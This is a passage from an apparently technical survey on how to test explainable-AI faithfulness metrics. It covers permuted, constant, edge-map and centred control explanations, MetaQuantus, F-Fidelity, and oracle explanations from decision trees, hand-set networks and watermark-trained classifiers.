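The toy model shows how strong this effect is. Let each feature be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and multiply every correct curve by a factor k. A feature whose true effect is +h or −h then has a curve with values +kh and −kh. Its average squared error is (1 − k)²h² if the values are in the right places and (1 + k)²h² if they are swapped. A random permutation swaps them half the time, so the expected error is (1 + k²)h². Dividing by the variance h² and subtracting from 1 gives

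intact score = 2k − k²

permuted score = −k²

fall = 2k

With correct curves (k = 1), the score falls from 1 to −1. With curves half that size, it falls half as far, from 0.75 to −0.25, even though the curves have the same shape and rank the features identically. The size of the fall therefore depends on the size of the claimed effects. The fitted weights in the table's last column correct errors of scale. They raise LIME's score by 0.222 but SHAP's by only 0.025, so much of LIME's apparent weakness is due to scale.

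### Running the pipeline with no explanation

The permuted control shows that the score depends on the shape of the curves, but it doesn't show where that shape came from. For SHAP and LIME, the shape could come from the averaging step. When features are correlated, averages within groups can pick up patterns that a PDP curve misses, which might give SHAP an advantage unrelated to its attributions.

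Selbæk and Hammer therefore ran the pipeline without explanations, applying the same grouping and averaging to the model's own predictions instead of attributions. For this comparison they combined the resulting curves using fitted weights, because each curve contains the model's full average response at each feature value, and adding them would count the same signal many times.

The control averaged 0.781, compared with 0.823 for SHAP, 0.806 for ALE and 0.805 for PDP. The lead over the control was statistically clear for SHAP (p = 0.001) and PDP (p = 0.011), but less so for ALE (p = 0.082). Selbæk and Hammer write that every explanation method outperforms the control. Their figures don't support this for LIME, because it is missing from the comparison and its average with fitted weights, 0.762, is lower than the control's.

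With unit weights, SHAP beats its permuted version by more than 1.2, but with fitted weights it beats the control by only 0.042. The control is somewhat informative because it uses the model's predictions, and a plot of average prediction against feature value is already a simple explanation. The 0.042 is best read as what SHAP adds to such plots on this metric.

### Six metrics on the same ladder

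Selbæk and Hammer then compared their metric with five established ones. They paired each intact explanation with four damaged versions, three with different levels of noise and one permuted, and counted how often each metric gave the intact version the better score. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They averaged the results within each dataset before averaging across datasets.

Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of features with their average values and correlates each set's total attribution with the drop in output. Infidelity makes small random changes to the input and takes the squared difference between the change in output that the attributions imply and the actual change. Max-sensitivity measures robustness, while complexity and sparseness measure how concentrated the attributions are.

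| Metric | σ = 0.5 (%) | σ = 1 (%) | σ = 2 (%) | Permuted (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 98.0 |
| Rebuilt predictions (R²) | 93.2 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 96.7 |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| Infidelity | 75.7 | 88.7 | 96.2 | 34.7 | 73.8 |
| Sparseness | 36.8 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| Complexity | 34.1 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 28.3 | 32.4 |

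The difference between the top two metrics is not statistically significant over 13 datasets (p = 0.37), and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that theirs is better. Max-sensitivity does equally well at every level of damage, probably because any noise makes a curve jagged, so its result is little evidence of how well it detects wrong explanations that are smooth.

Infidelity detects heavy noise but usually gives the permuted explanation the better score. Selbæk and Hammer argue that this is because permuting preserves the sizes of the effects, and infidelity largely tests size. That would account for a success rate near 50 per cent, but not the observed 35 per cent.

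Interpolation may explain the rest. Between two stored points, a curve takes a weighted average of their values. Neighbouring values on a smooth curve are similar, so averaging changes them little. On a permuted curve they are unrelated and partly cancel, which makes the attributions smaller on average. Infidelity may score these smaller attributions as better, because it uses small changes to the input, which test the slope at a point, whereas a SHAP value gives the feature's whole contribution. When the slope and the SHAP value differ in sign, as they often do, larger attributions produce larger errors. This would also explain why infidelity detects added noise, which makes attributions larger. Selbæk and Hammer did not test this possibility. If it is right, part of infidelity's failure comes from how they built the control.

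Complexity and sparseness usually score the damaged version better, because noise tends to concentrate importance on fewer features. Their success rates barely change between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, so they don't track the amount of damage either. The permuted control can change both metrics because it changes the effects at a given input, whereas shuffling one attribution's scores among the features would leave both the same.

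Selbæk and Hammer caution that the ladder may favour some metrics because it damages curves. Their own metric uses the curves directly, while several of the others use attributions derived from them. Damaging the SHAP values before averaging them into curves might produce a different order. They are more confident about which metrics fail than about which succeed, since a metric that ranks a permuted explanation above an intact one isn't measuring faithfulness.

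The kind of damage matters too, and a ladder is most useful when its damage resembles the mistakes that real explanation methods make. If a tester halved every curve instead of adding noise, faithfulness correlation would not change, because a correlation ignores scale, while R² in the toy model would fall from 1 to 0.75. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a similar problem with Average Drop, a metric for image explanations that measures how far the class probability falls when the model sees only the highlighted part of the image. Highlighting extra, irrelevant areas reveals more of the image and is unlikely to lower the probability, so the metric doesn't penalise it.

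### A ladder for image explanations

Selbæk and Hammer compared each damaged version only with the intact one. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, had earlier tested whether metrics correctly rank several versions by amount of damage. They took heatmaps from two attribution methods and replaced or disturbed them with noise in proportions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They computed the rank correlation between each metric's ordering of the six versions and the true order. The table covers metrics that remove the highlighted pixels, with signs set so that 1 is the correct order and −1 is its exact reverse.

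| Images and heatmap method | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |

GradCAM produces coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network. On the small CIFAR-100 photographs, ROAR ranked these heatmaps almost exactly backwards, with the noisiest first. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's errors partly to the pattern of removed pixels, which leaks information about the class into the retrained network. Their own metric, F-Fidelity, did better. It trains the classifier further on images with random parts missing, so that altered images resemble its training data, and then removes only a random portion of the highlighted pixels. Unlike ROAR, it never uses the explanation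 in training.

The fault more likely lies in what happens when the highlighted pixels are removed than in the GradCAM heatmaps themselves. Poor heatmaps could also explain the result, since noise need not have made them worse. But in the same experiment, all the metrics ordered the six versions perfectly when they kept the highlighted pixels and removed the rest, so the intact heatmaps did contain information about the classifier.

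### MetaQuantus

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) disturb the input or the model's weights instead of damaging explanations directly. They argue that nobody can verify the quality of an explanation of a neural network, but anyone can check whether a disturbance changes the prediction. Their framework, MetaQuantus, recomputes the explanations after each disturbance and checks how the metric's scores respond. A disturbance is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if the class changes. For images, minor disturbances add noise between −0.001 and 0.001 to each pixel, and disruptive ones add noise between 0 and 1.

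A good metric should ignore minor disturbances and react to disruptive ones. MetaQuantus measures this with four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Stable scores: the average p-value from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired data, comparing scores before and after a minor disturbance.
- Changed scores: 1 minus the same average for disruptive disturbances.
- Stable ranking: how often an explanation method keeps its rank among the methods after a minor disturbance.
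- Lower scores: how often an explanation scores worse after a disruptive disturbance than before it.

The overall score is the average of the four. To check the framework, Hedström and colleagues invented two fake metrics that ignore the explanation. One always returns the same set of scores, and the other draws scores at random. The table compares them with some of the ten real metrics tested on ImageNet, with results averaged over disturbances to the input and to the model.

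| Metric | Stable ranking | Lower scores after disruption | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Sparseness | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Complexity | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Pointing game | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Fake metric, unchanging scores | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Fake metric, random scores | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

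Pixel-flipping, a removal-based metric that replaces pixels in order of importance, had the highest overall score. Faithfulness correlation ranked first on Selbæk and Hammer's ladder but had the lowest overall score of the ten metrics, below a fake metric that never responds to anything. Sparseness ranked third overall, although it usually gave better scores to damaged explanations on that ladder.

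The two tests measure different things about faithfulness correlation. Selbæk and Hammer tested whether it could detect damage to explanations of tabular models, using 200 examples at a time. Its stable-ranking score measures how often it puts three gradient-based explanations of a single photograph in the same order twice. It did so about as often as guessing would, which is a third of the time. The results can both be right if the metric detects large errors on average but is too noisy to rank explanations of similar quality on one image. The result for sparseness is less puzzling, since a simple formula can give very consistent scores without measuring faithfulness.

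The overall score is also hard to interpret. When a disturbance has no systematic effect on a metric but the scores still vary a little by chance, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A well-behaved metric with some randomness therefore gets about 0.5 for stable scores, while one that never changes gets 1.

The other problem is that disruption may not make an explanation worse. Suppose a perfect faithfulness metric scores explanations that are always correct. After the weights are scrambled, the new explanation correctly describes the scrambled model, so it gets the same top score as before. The metric would get 1 on both stability measures and 0 on both reaction measures, for an overall 0.5, the same as the fake metric with unchanging scores. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that scores need not always fall after disruption and don't expect real metrics to reach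 1 on that measure. They also stress that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid, because consistent scores may not measure the intended property.

MetaQuantus is more convincing when it shows that a metric doesn't react at all. The pointing game awards a point if the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object, so nearly any explanation succeeds when the box covers most of the image. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, found an extreme case in satellite images, where a single forest may fill the frame. When it does, two metrics that reward attributions for falling on the labelled area always return 1. These two metrics scored 0.51 and 0.52 overall, barely above the fake metric that never changes.

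The local Lipschitz estimate, which measures robustness, had the highest score in that study, 0.79. Klotz and colleagues use MetaQuantus scores to decide which metrics to trust when choosing an explanation method. *CNN-based explanation ensembling for dataset, representation and explanations evaluation* (2024) also took these scores into account when selecting its metrics. This is reasonable for choosing between two metrics of the same property, but it can mislead when the metrics measure different properties. A robustness metric may earn a high score for consistency without measuring whether a stable explanation is true.

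*Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) criticises the framework for relying on general principles instead of explanations with known properties. The paper tests robustness metrics on explanations made of random noise, which are certain to be unstable, so the correct score is known in advance.

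## Constant and input-only explanations

A metric that measures only stability gives random noise a bad score, because noise changes completely from one input to the next. The metric therefore passes a random-noise control even though it measures nothing about the model. A constant explanation reveals this flaw because it is stable but contains no information about the model. An input-only explanation, such as an edge map, tests for a different weakness, because it follows the image closely enough to look convincing.

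### Perfect stability

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined max-sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by at most a small distance r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here Φ(x) is the list of scores for input x, and the bars give the length of a difference. Lower max-sensitivity is better. For a constant explanation, Φ(y) equals Φ(x) for every y, so max-sensitivity is 0, the lowest possible value, whatever the scores are.

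A correct explanation can score worse on max-sensitivity than a constant one. Suppose a model with one input computes f(x) = x², and the explanation is the slope, 2x. Moving x by r changes the slope by 2r, so the correct explanation has a max-sensitivity of 2r. The constant explanation "the slope is always 5" gets 0.

Constant explanations are sometimes correct. The toy model f = 4a + 2b + c + 0d has slopes 4, 2, 1 and 0 at every input, so a constant explanation that lists those slopes is right. A constant explanation works as a negative control only if the tester chooses its scores without using the model, and it works better if the model relies on different features for different inputs.

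Yeh and colleagues call the constant optimum "vacuous" and treat sensitivity as a partial measure, to be used with infidelity. In the toy model, removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 4, 2, 1 and 0, so the correct slopes have an infidelity of 0. An explanation that gives each feature an equal share of the output, 1.75, has an infidelity of 2.19. Both explanations have a max-sensitivity of 0, so only infidelity distinguishes them.

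Yeh and colleagues also found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can improve both max-sensitivity and infidelity. On handwritten digits, this smoothing cut the max-sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, it halved max-sensitivity, from 1.16 to 0.59, but only reduced infidelity from 0.25 to 0.24. The explanation they designed to minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity on ImageNet, 0.04, but the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33. Greater stability is therefore weak evidence of greater faithfulness. Both metrics are still widely used, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes them as standard.

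In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) ran the constant control on a newer family of stability scores. Each score is 1/(1 + drift), where drift is the average change in the explanation under a small disturbance or from one time step to the next. The table compares stability over time with a measure of usefulness based on how well an explanation's top-ranked features predict the outcome.

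| Explanation | Stability over time | Usefulness (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Depends only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average attribution | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that stability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. The constant explanation supports their view that stability is not sufficient, but their claim that it is necessary is harder to reconcile with the table, where the least stable explanation is the most useful.

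Across three datasets, their random control drifted by between 6 and 33 under input noise, far more than any real method. Yet it drifted by at most 0.006 over time, less than integrated gradients, SHAP, DeepLift or permutation importance. Noise redrawn at every time step should drift more than a real attribution, so the temporal test may have reused the same random scores at each step, which would make them a constant explanation.

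### Perfect simplicity

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines complexity as entropy. The evaluator divides each feature's absolute score by the total, which gives shares p₁ to p_d for d features, and computes

complexity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_d ln p_d)

where a share of 0 contributes nothing. Each term −p ln p is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The sum is therefore 0 only when one feature has the whole share, and no explanation can score better than that.

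The worst case follows from the shape of the logarithm. Because it curves downwards, the average of ln(1/p) cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of 1/p. Weighting each feature by its share gives

complexity = Σ p ln(1/p) ≤ ln(Σ p × 1/p) = ln d

with equality when all features have the same share. The definition's source acknowledges that such a uniform explanation counts as complex even if it is faithful.

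Sparseness behaves the same way. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) measures it with the Gini index, which is 0 when all scores are equal and 1 − 1/d when only one of the d features has a nonzero score. The table applies both metrics to the toy model.

| Scores for a, b, c, d | Complexity (lower is simpler) | Sparseness (higher is simpler) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
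| 4, 2, 1, 0 (oracle) | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 | 0 |

The explanation in the top row names only d, the one feature that the model ignores, and gets the best possible score on both metrics. This matters more when developers optimise for simplicity. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) adds the Gini index to a model's training objective. The index alone would favour a model with all its importance on one feature. Training changes the model along with its attributions, so the simpler explanation may be true. If an explanation method optimised the same index for a fixed model, its explanations would get simpler even though the model had not changed.

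### The tie-breaking trap

Removal-based metrics need an order in which to remove features. A uniform explanation doesn't provide one, so its score depends on how the software breaks ties. In the toy model, code that removes tied features in the order they are listed would remove a, b, c and then d. This is also the oracle order, so the uniform explanation would get a perfect 5.67. Code that starts from the end of the list would give it 1.33, the lowest possible score. Breaking ties at random gives 3.5 on average, the same as a random explanation, which is appropriate because a uniform explanation contains no ranking.

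A constant explanation with four different scores has no ties, but if the tester picked the scores blindly, its result can also be anywhere between 1.33 and 5.67. Unlike with a random explanation, the result doesn't average out over many inputs. If every input to the toy model is 1, a lucky constant gets 5.67 every time. A tester should therefore try several constants.

Code usually lists an image's pixels row by row from the top left, so breaking a uniform map's ties in that order removes a solid band from the top of the image. Removing a solid block can give a very different score from removing scattered pixels of the same total area, as Song and colleagues found with ROAR. The same problem affects real attributions that give many pixels a score of exactly 0, because the tie-breaking rule determines the order of those pixels once the others have been removed. Averaging over several random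 tie-breaks avoids this.

Correlation metrics can be undefined for uniform explanations. Faithfulness correlation, for example, is defined only if the total attribution varies between random sets of features. If the sets are equally large, a uniform explanation gives them all the same total, and the correlation formula divides zero by zero. The uniform explanation's average score then depends on whether the software records a 0 or skips the input.

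### Edge maps

A Sobel filter compares the brightness of neighbouring pixels and gives high scores to sharp transitions. It uses no model, yet *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that edge maps look strikingly similar to the output of some attribution methods. Someone who sees a bird's outline in a heatmap may take it as confirmation that the classifier recognised the bird by its shape. The paper warns of this confirmation bias, since the outline would appear whatever features the classifier used.

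Hooker and colleagues used a Sobel edge filter as a control in ROAR, alongside random scores. They report that gradients, integrated gradients and guided backprop did no better than the edge map on any dataset or at any level of removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad far outperformed it.

Later work has weakened the case against the three basic methods. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to pixels with large negative attributions, which ROAR leaves in the image. These pixels may even support the right class. A classifier turns its raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a pixel that raises the right class's score a little and other classes' scores a lot can lower the right class's probability. Its attribution for that probability is then negative.

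When Cai and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute size of their integrated gradients, the method did better than random removal, with accuracy after retraining 6 per cent lower. The original comparison with the Sobel filter put only the real methods at a disadvantage, because edge strength has no negative values. Ranking everything by absolute size would be fairer.

### Fourteen metrics and three dummy maps

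In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) tested 14 metrics on three "dummy" maps. The first gave each pixel a random score between 0 and 1, the second was a Sobel edge map, and the third was a Gaussian, a smooth spot at the centre that was the same for every image.

Stassin and colleagues mixed the dummies with heatmaps from nine real methods, including integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backprop and GradCAM. They ran 2,000 ImageNet photographs through two networks (ResNet-50 and VGG-16) and 2,000 small CIFAR-10 images through another ResNet-50. They used each metric to rank the 12 maps for each image, then averaged the ranks.

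The Gaussian ranked poorly on all three complexity metrics, as Stassin and colleagues expected from a large spot, but a tester could make the same uninformative explanation look very simple by narrowing the spot. If the spot's standard deviation is σ pixels, its entropy is about 1 + ln(2πσ²), which is 7.4 for σ = 10 and 2.8 for σ = 1. A uniform map of the same 224-by-224 image has an entropy of 10.8.

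One of the three metrics, effective complexity, counts how many scores exceed a threshold. Subhash and colleagues define effective complexity differently, as the smallest number of important features that must be kept for the model's expected loss to stay within a set tolerance. Their version requires running the model, so an explanation that names one irrelevant feature would not automatically count as simple.

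**Robustness.** As expected from the derivation above, the Gaussian came first on max-sensitivity and on a variant that averages the changes. Random and Sobel maps ranked poorly on both, but Sobel was one of the best methods on the local Lipschitz estimate, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input.

Stassin and colleagues consider this a fault because noise in an image creates new edges, but the metric may be correct. A Sobel filter adds neighbouring pixels with fixed weights, so a change in the image can change the edge map by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change. Yeh and colleagues point out that gradient explanations of common networks may have no such limit. It is harder to explain why max-sensitivity, which measures nearly the same thing, gave a different result. The local Lipschitz estimate's high MetaQuantus score does not show that its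 result is correct, because that score measures consistency.

Two randomisation metrics measure how much an explanation changes when the tester scrambles the network's weights or requests an explanation for another class. Sobel and Gaussian maps cannot change in either case, and they ranked poorly. Random maps ranked well because the software drew new noise each time. Using the same noise before and after the change would remove this advantage.

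Stassin and colleagues expected all three dummy explanations to rank near the bottom on the six faithfulness metrics, but no metric ranked them there for every network and dataset. Pixel-flipping and selectivity, which removes square patches instead of single pixels, both gave random maps a good rank on ResNet-50. One monotonicity metric ranked the Gaussian best or worst, depending on the dataset. On VGG-16, all the methods had such similar average ranks that the metrics hardly distinguished between them.

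Pixel-flipping's result is probably due partly to scattered removal, since random maps spread black pixels over the whole image and make it look unnatural. Stassin and colleagues noticed that gradient methods, whose heatmaps are also sparse and grainy, usually outperformed the others on faithfulness metrics. ROAR favours smooth maps, so the ranking of a smooth map and a grainy one can reverse depending on whether the evaluator retrains the network.

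The random maps are the clearest evidence against the metrics. The Gaussian and Sobel maps are weaker controls because a network that recognises objects often does rely on something near the centre with sharp edges. A sound metric might therefore reasonably rank them above a poor attribution method. A metric doesn't have to rank all three kinds of map last to measure faithfulness, but this doesn't justify ranking the Gaussian first.

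The rankings also depended on the replacement value. Stassin and colleagues tried black, white and two kinds of random value, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Selectivity was the most consistent, with every τ above 0.85. For pixel-flipping and one of the monotonicity metrics, τ was sometimes below 0.2. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.2 means that changing the replacement value reverses the order of about 26 of the 66 pairs among the 12 maps. Stassin and colleagues recommend testing several replacement values.

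The experiment covers only convolutional networks and images, and later results suggest that its conclusion about faithfulness metrics does not hold everywhere. Faithfulness correlation, one of the six, did very well on Selbæk and Hammer's damage ladder for tabular data, although ranking 12 maps of a single photograph is a harder task. For images, Zheng and colleagues have since reduced the problem of unnatural inputs with F-Fidelity.

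### Pointing at the centre

Photographers usually put their subject near the middle of the frame, a habit that *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) calls photographer bias. *Corner Cases* (2025) confirms that the main object is central in most ImageNet images. A constant explanation that always highlights the centre can therefore do well on localisation tests, which check whether the highlighted area falls on the object.

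*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) included this control in the pointing game. The table gives one network's success rates, in per cent, on two photograph collections. Images count as difficult if the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object is present.

| Explanation | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
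|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 68.1 | 41.3 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
| Gradient | 78.6 | 59.8 | 38.7 | 30.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 78.7 | 61.7 | 43.0 | 37.0 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer. It scores 68.1 per cent on VOC07, slightly less than the control of always pointing at the centre. On the difficult images, the gradient's lead over the centre grows from 9.1 to 17.2 points, so these images are better for telling explanations apart. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) also found that pointing at the centre was surprisingly accurate on ImageNet, and made the test harder in response.

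*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) used a centred Gaussian as a control for methods that locate objects without having seen their positions in training. The control scored 48.9 on ImageNet, 55.9 on bird photographs and 46.7 on OpenImages, another photograph collection. Class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of GradCAM, averaged 62.4, 70.8 and 60.5. The raw scores therefore overstate CAM's performance, which was only about 14 points better than the control on each dataset.

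On OpenImages, SmoothGrad averaged less than the control's 46.7, both when applied to plain gradients (49.1, 48.3 and 39.6 on three networks) and when applied to guided backprop (43.2, 47.8 and 43.7). The width of the control's Gaussian made no difference, because these tests depend only on the order of the pixels' scores.

A heatmap that scores below the centre control is a poor guide to where the object is. It could still be faithful, since the network may have used the background. If a network gives more weight to the centre of every image, a centred map is partly faithful to that network.

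### When a high score is a fault

Defenders of robustness and complexity metrics can reply that these metrics were not designed to measure faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues classify metrics by the property each is meant to measure, and list fidelity separately from continuity (stability under small changes) and parsimony (simplicity). On this view, a perfect score for a constant or single-feature explanation misleads only readers who take it as a measure of overall quality.

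The reply works for each metric taken alone, but it doesn't justify a faithfulness metric that favours random maps, and it fails when evaluators average several metrics into one number. Suppose a leaderboard rescales faithfulness and simplicity in the toy model to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. The oracle gets 1 for faithfulness and 0.31 for simplicity, an average of 0.66. An explanation that names only c gets 1 for simplicity. With random tie-breaking, its expected removal score is 3.0, below the 3.5 of a random order, and this 3.0 rescales to a faithfulness of 0.38. Its average is therefore 0.69, higher than the oracle's.

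Evaluators can avoid this by requiring an explanation to pass a faithfulness test before they count its stability or simplicity. Sengupta and colleagues similarly propose combining their stability score with a minimum standard of usefulness. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that metric developers publish a metric's limits in a standard form. One field, "gaming risk", describes how a method could score well without improving the property that the metric targets. Strictly, a constant explanation does not game max-sensitivity, because it has the stability that the metric measures. It belongs in the limitations field, which lists when not to use the metric, such as when choosing an explanation method on stability alone.

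## Oracle explanations and how the right answer is known

A metric that gives uninformative explanations low scores could still rank a mediocre explanation above a correct one. To detect this failure, testers need an oracle explanation, which is one known to be correct. They can get one by using a model simple enough to read, training a network on data that leave it only one feature to learn from, or building a network that runs a known program.

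### Models simple enough to read

The weights of a linear model describe its whole computation. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compares explanations directly with those weights and calls the result "ground truth fidelity". But the weights alone don't explain a single prediction, because each feature's contribution also depends on its value and on the replacement value the tester compares it with. Suppose f = 0.7a + 0.3b, with a = 1 and b = 5. If the replacement value is 0 for both features, a contributes 0.7 and b contributes 1.5. If the replacement value for b is 4 instead, b contributes 0.3, less than a.

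Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features. They trained one tree on each of two collections of 52,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. Each image's label is a number that depends on how many of each shape it contains. They explained each prediction by marking the pixels the tree tested to reach it and weighting them by impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are at each test. They treated these explanations as perfect and scored them on 2,000 images from each collection.

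| Metric | Score taken as perfect | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86.3 million |

The faithfulness estimate correlates importance scores with the effect of removing one region at a time, and region perturbation removes patches in order of importance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that all four metrics are unreliable because the explanations did not get a perfect score on any of them.

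That conclusion is too strong for two of the metrics, region perturbation and infidelity. Region perturbation averages drops in output, so its maximum depends on the model, and even a correct order may not reach it. In the toy model, the oracle scored 5.67 out of 7. The infidelity figures probably reflect a mismatch of units. Each tree outputs averages of training labels, which lie between −0.92 and 0.92, so no removal can change the output by more than 1.83, or 3.4 when squared. An infidelity of 86 million must therefore come from the size of the explanation's scores multiplied by the changes in pixel values. Impurity isn't measured in units of output, so an explanation could mark the right pixels and still have an infidelity this high.

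The tested pixels are also a debatable choice of right answer. Suppose a tree outputs 1 only if pixels a and b are both 1, and it tests a first. When both are 0, it stops after testing a, so the explanation includes only a, even though changing a to 1 would leave the output at 0. A tree that tests b first could give the same output for every input, but its explanation would include only b. Removal-based metrics use only the outputs, so they can't rank a above b for one tree and b above a for the other.

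The fall in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is better evidence of a fault, because black patches look much stranger on a textured background than on a black one. But the experiment included no random explanations for comparison.

### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set the weights of a 17-layer convolutional network by hand. The network counts the pixels of each target colour in an image and picks the commonest. Its basic part checks whether a whole number x is greater than i:

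greater(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged, so greater(x, i) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting greater(x, N) from greater(x, N − 1) gives 1 only when x equals N. Three such detectors check a pixel's red, green and blue values. The network adds their outputs, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, which gives 1 only if all three match. Later layers add up the matches. Every pixel of a target colour therefore affects its count equally, and background pixels have no effect.

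In a second version of the network, any colour absent from the data disrupts the counts through random connections. This imitates how unpredictably a trained network responds to strange images. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by how well they recovered the pixels that raise the predicted colour's score, then compared this ranking with each metric's ranking. The table gives the rank correlations.

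| Metric | New colours have no effect | New colours disrupt the count |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (adds pixels in order of importance) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (removes them in that order) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (compares attribution totals with output changes) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The correct pixels are the same in both versions, so the fall comes from how the network reacts to altered images. This supports Hooker and colleagues' explanation for the collapse in accuracy without retraining.

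The replacement value matters here too. Integrated gradients passed a test of agreement with the known pixels when it used the true background colour, a very dark grey, and failed when it used black. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines the right answer for most of its hand-built networks by setting features to 0. It tests attribution methods instead of metrics, and it exposed a fault in a popular library's version of DeepLift. On a network in which some features cancel out, that version gave those features large scores, with an error of 62.9. Correcting a normalisation step reduced the error to 0.

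### Features that a network has to use

Hand-set weights differ from trained ones, so some testers train a network in the usual way and control the data instead. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, proceeded as follows:

1. Collect photographs of two similar bird species, with 1,000 training and 100 test images of each.
2. Give each photograph a new label at random, so that the bird no longer predicts the label.
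3. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image with the new positive label.
4. Train a network and keep it if its test accuracy is above 95 per cent.

Without the artefact, a network can only guess. The probability of guessing at least 190 of the 200 test labels correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³, so a network that reaches this score must be using the artefact. Of 100 networks, 70 reached it. A correct attribution should put all its importance inside the altered area, but none of five methods did so consistently. SHAP came closest, putting an average of 69 per cent of its importance inside areas that covered 40 per cent of the image.

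Random relabelling is essential because a network may otherwise not use the planted feature. Yang's earlier benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), lacks this step. Zhou and colleagues object that a network trained on its background labels could classify images without using the planted object, because the background alone predicts the label. In an example of this problem, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy without using the central ones.

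Even when a network has to use the watermark, it may need only one letter of it. It may also recognise the negative class by the absence of a watermark. The altered area therefore shows where the evidence is, but not which pixels the network used. An attribution that highlights a single letter could be correct, and a metric could be right to score it above one that highlights the whole watermark.

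The answer becomes a range when the original features still carry some information. Suppose step 2 keeps each label with probability r and flips it otherwise, with r above 0.5. Let A be the accuracy that a perfect network could reach from the bird alone, which is at most r. With neither bird nor watermark, accuracy is 0.5. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution when it is added first and when it is added second:

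watermark = ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − A)]

bird = ½[(A − 0.5) + (1 − 1)]

The two values add up to 0.5, so the watermark's share is 1.5 − A, which is at least 1.5 − r. If r is 0.8, any share between 70 and 100 per cent is defensible.

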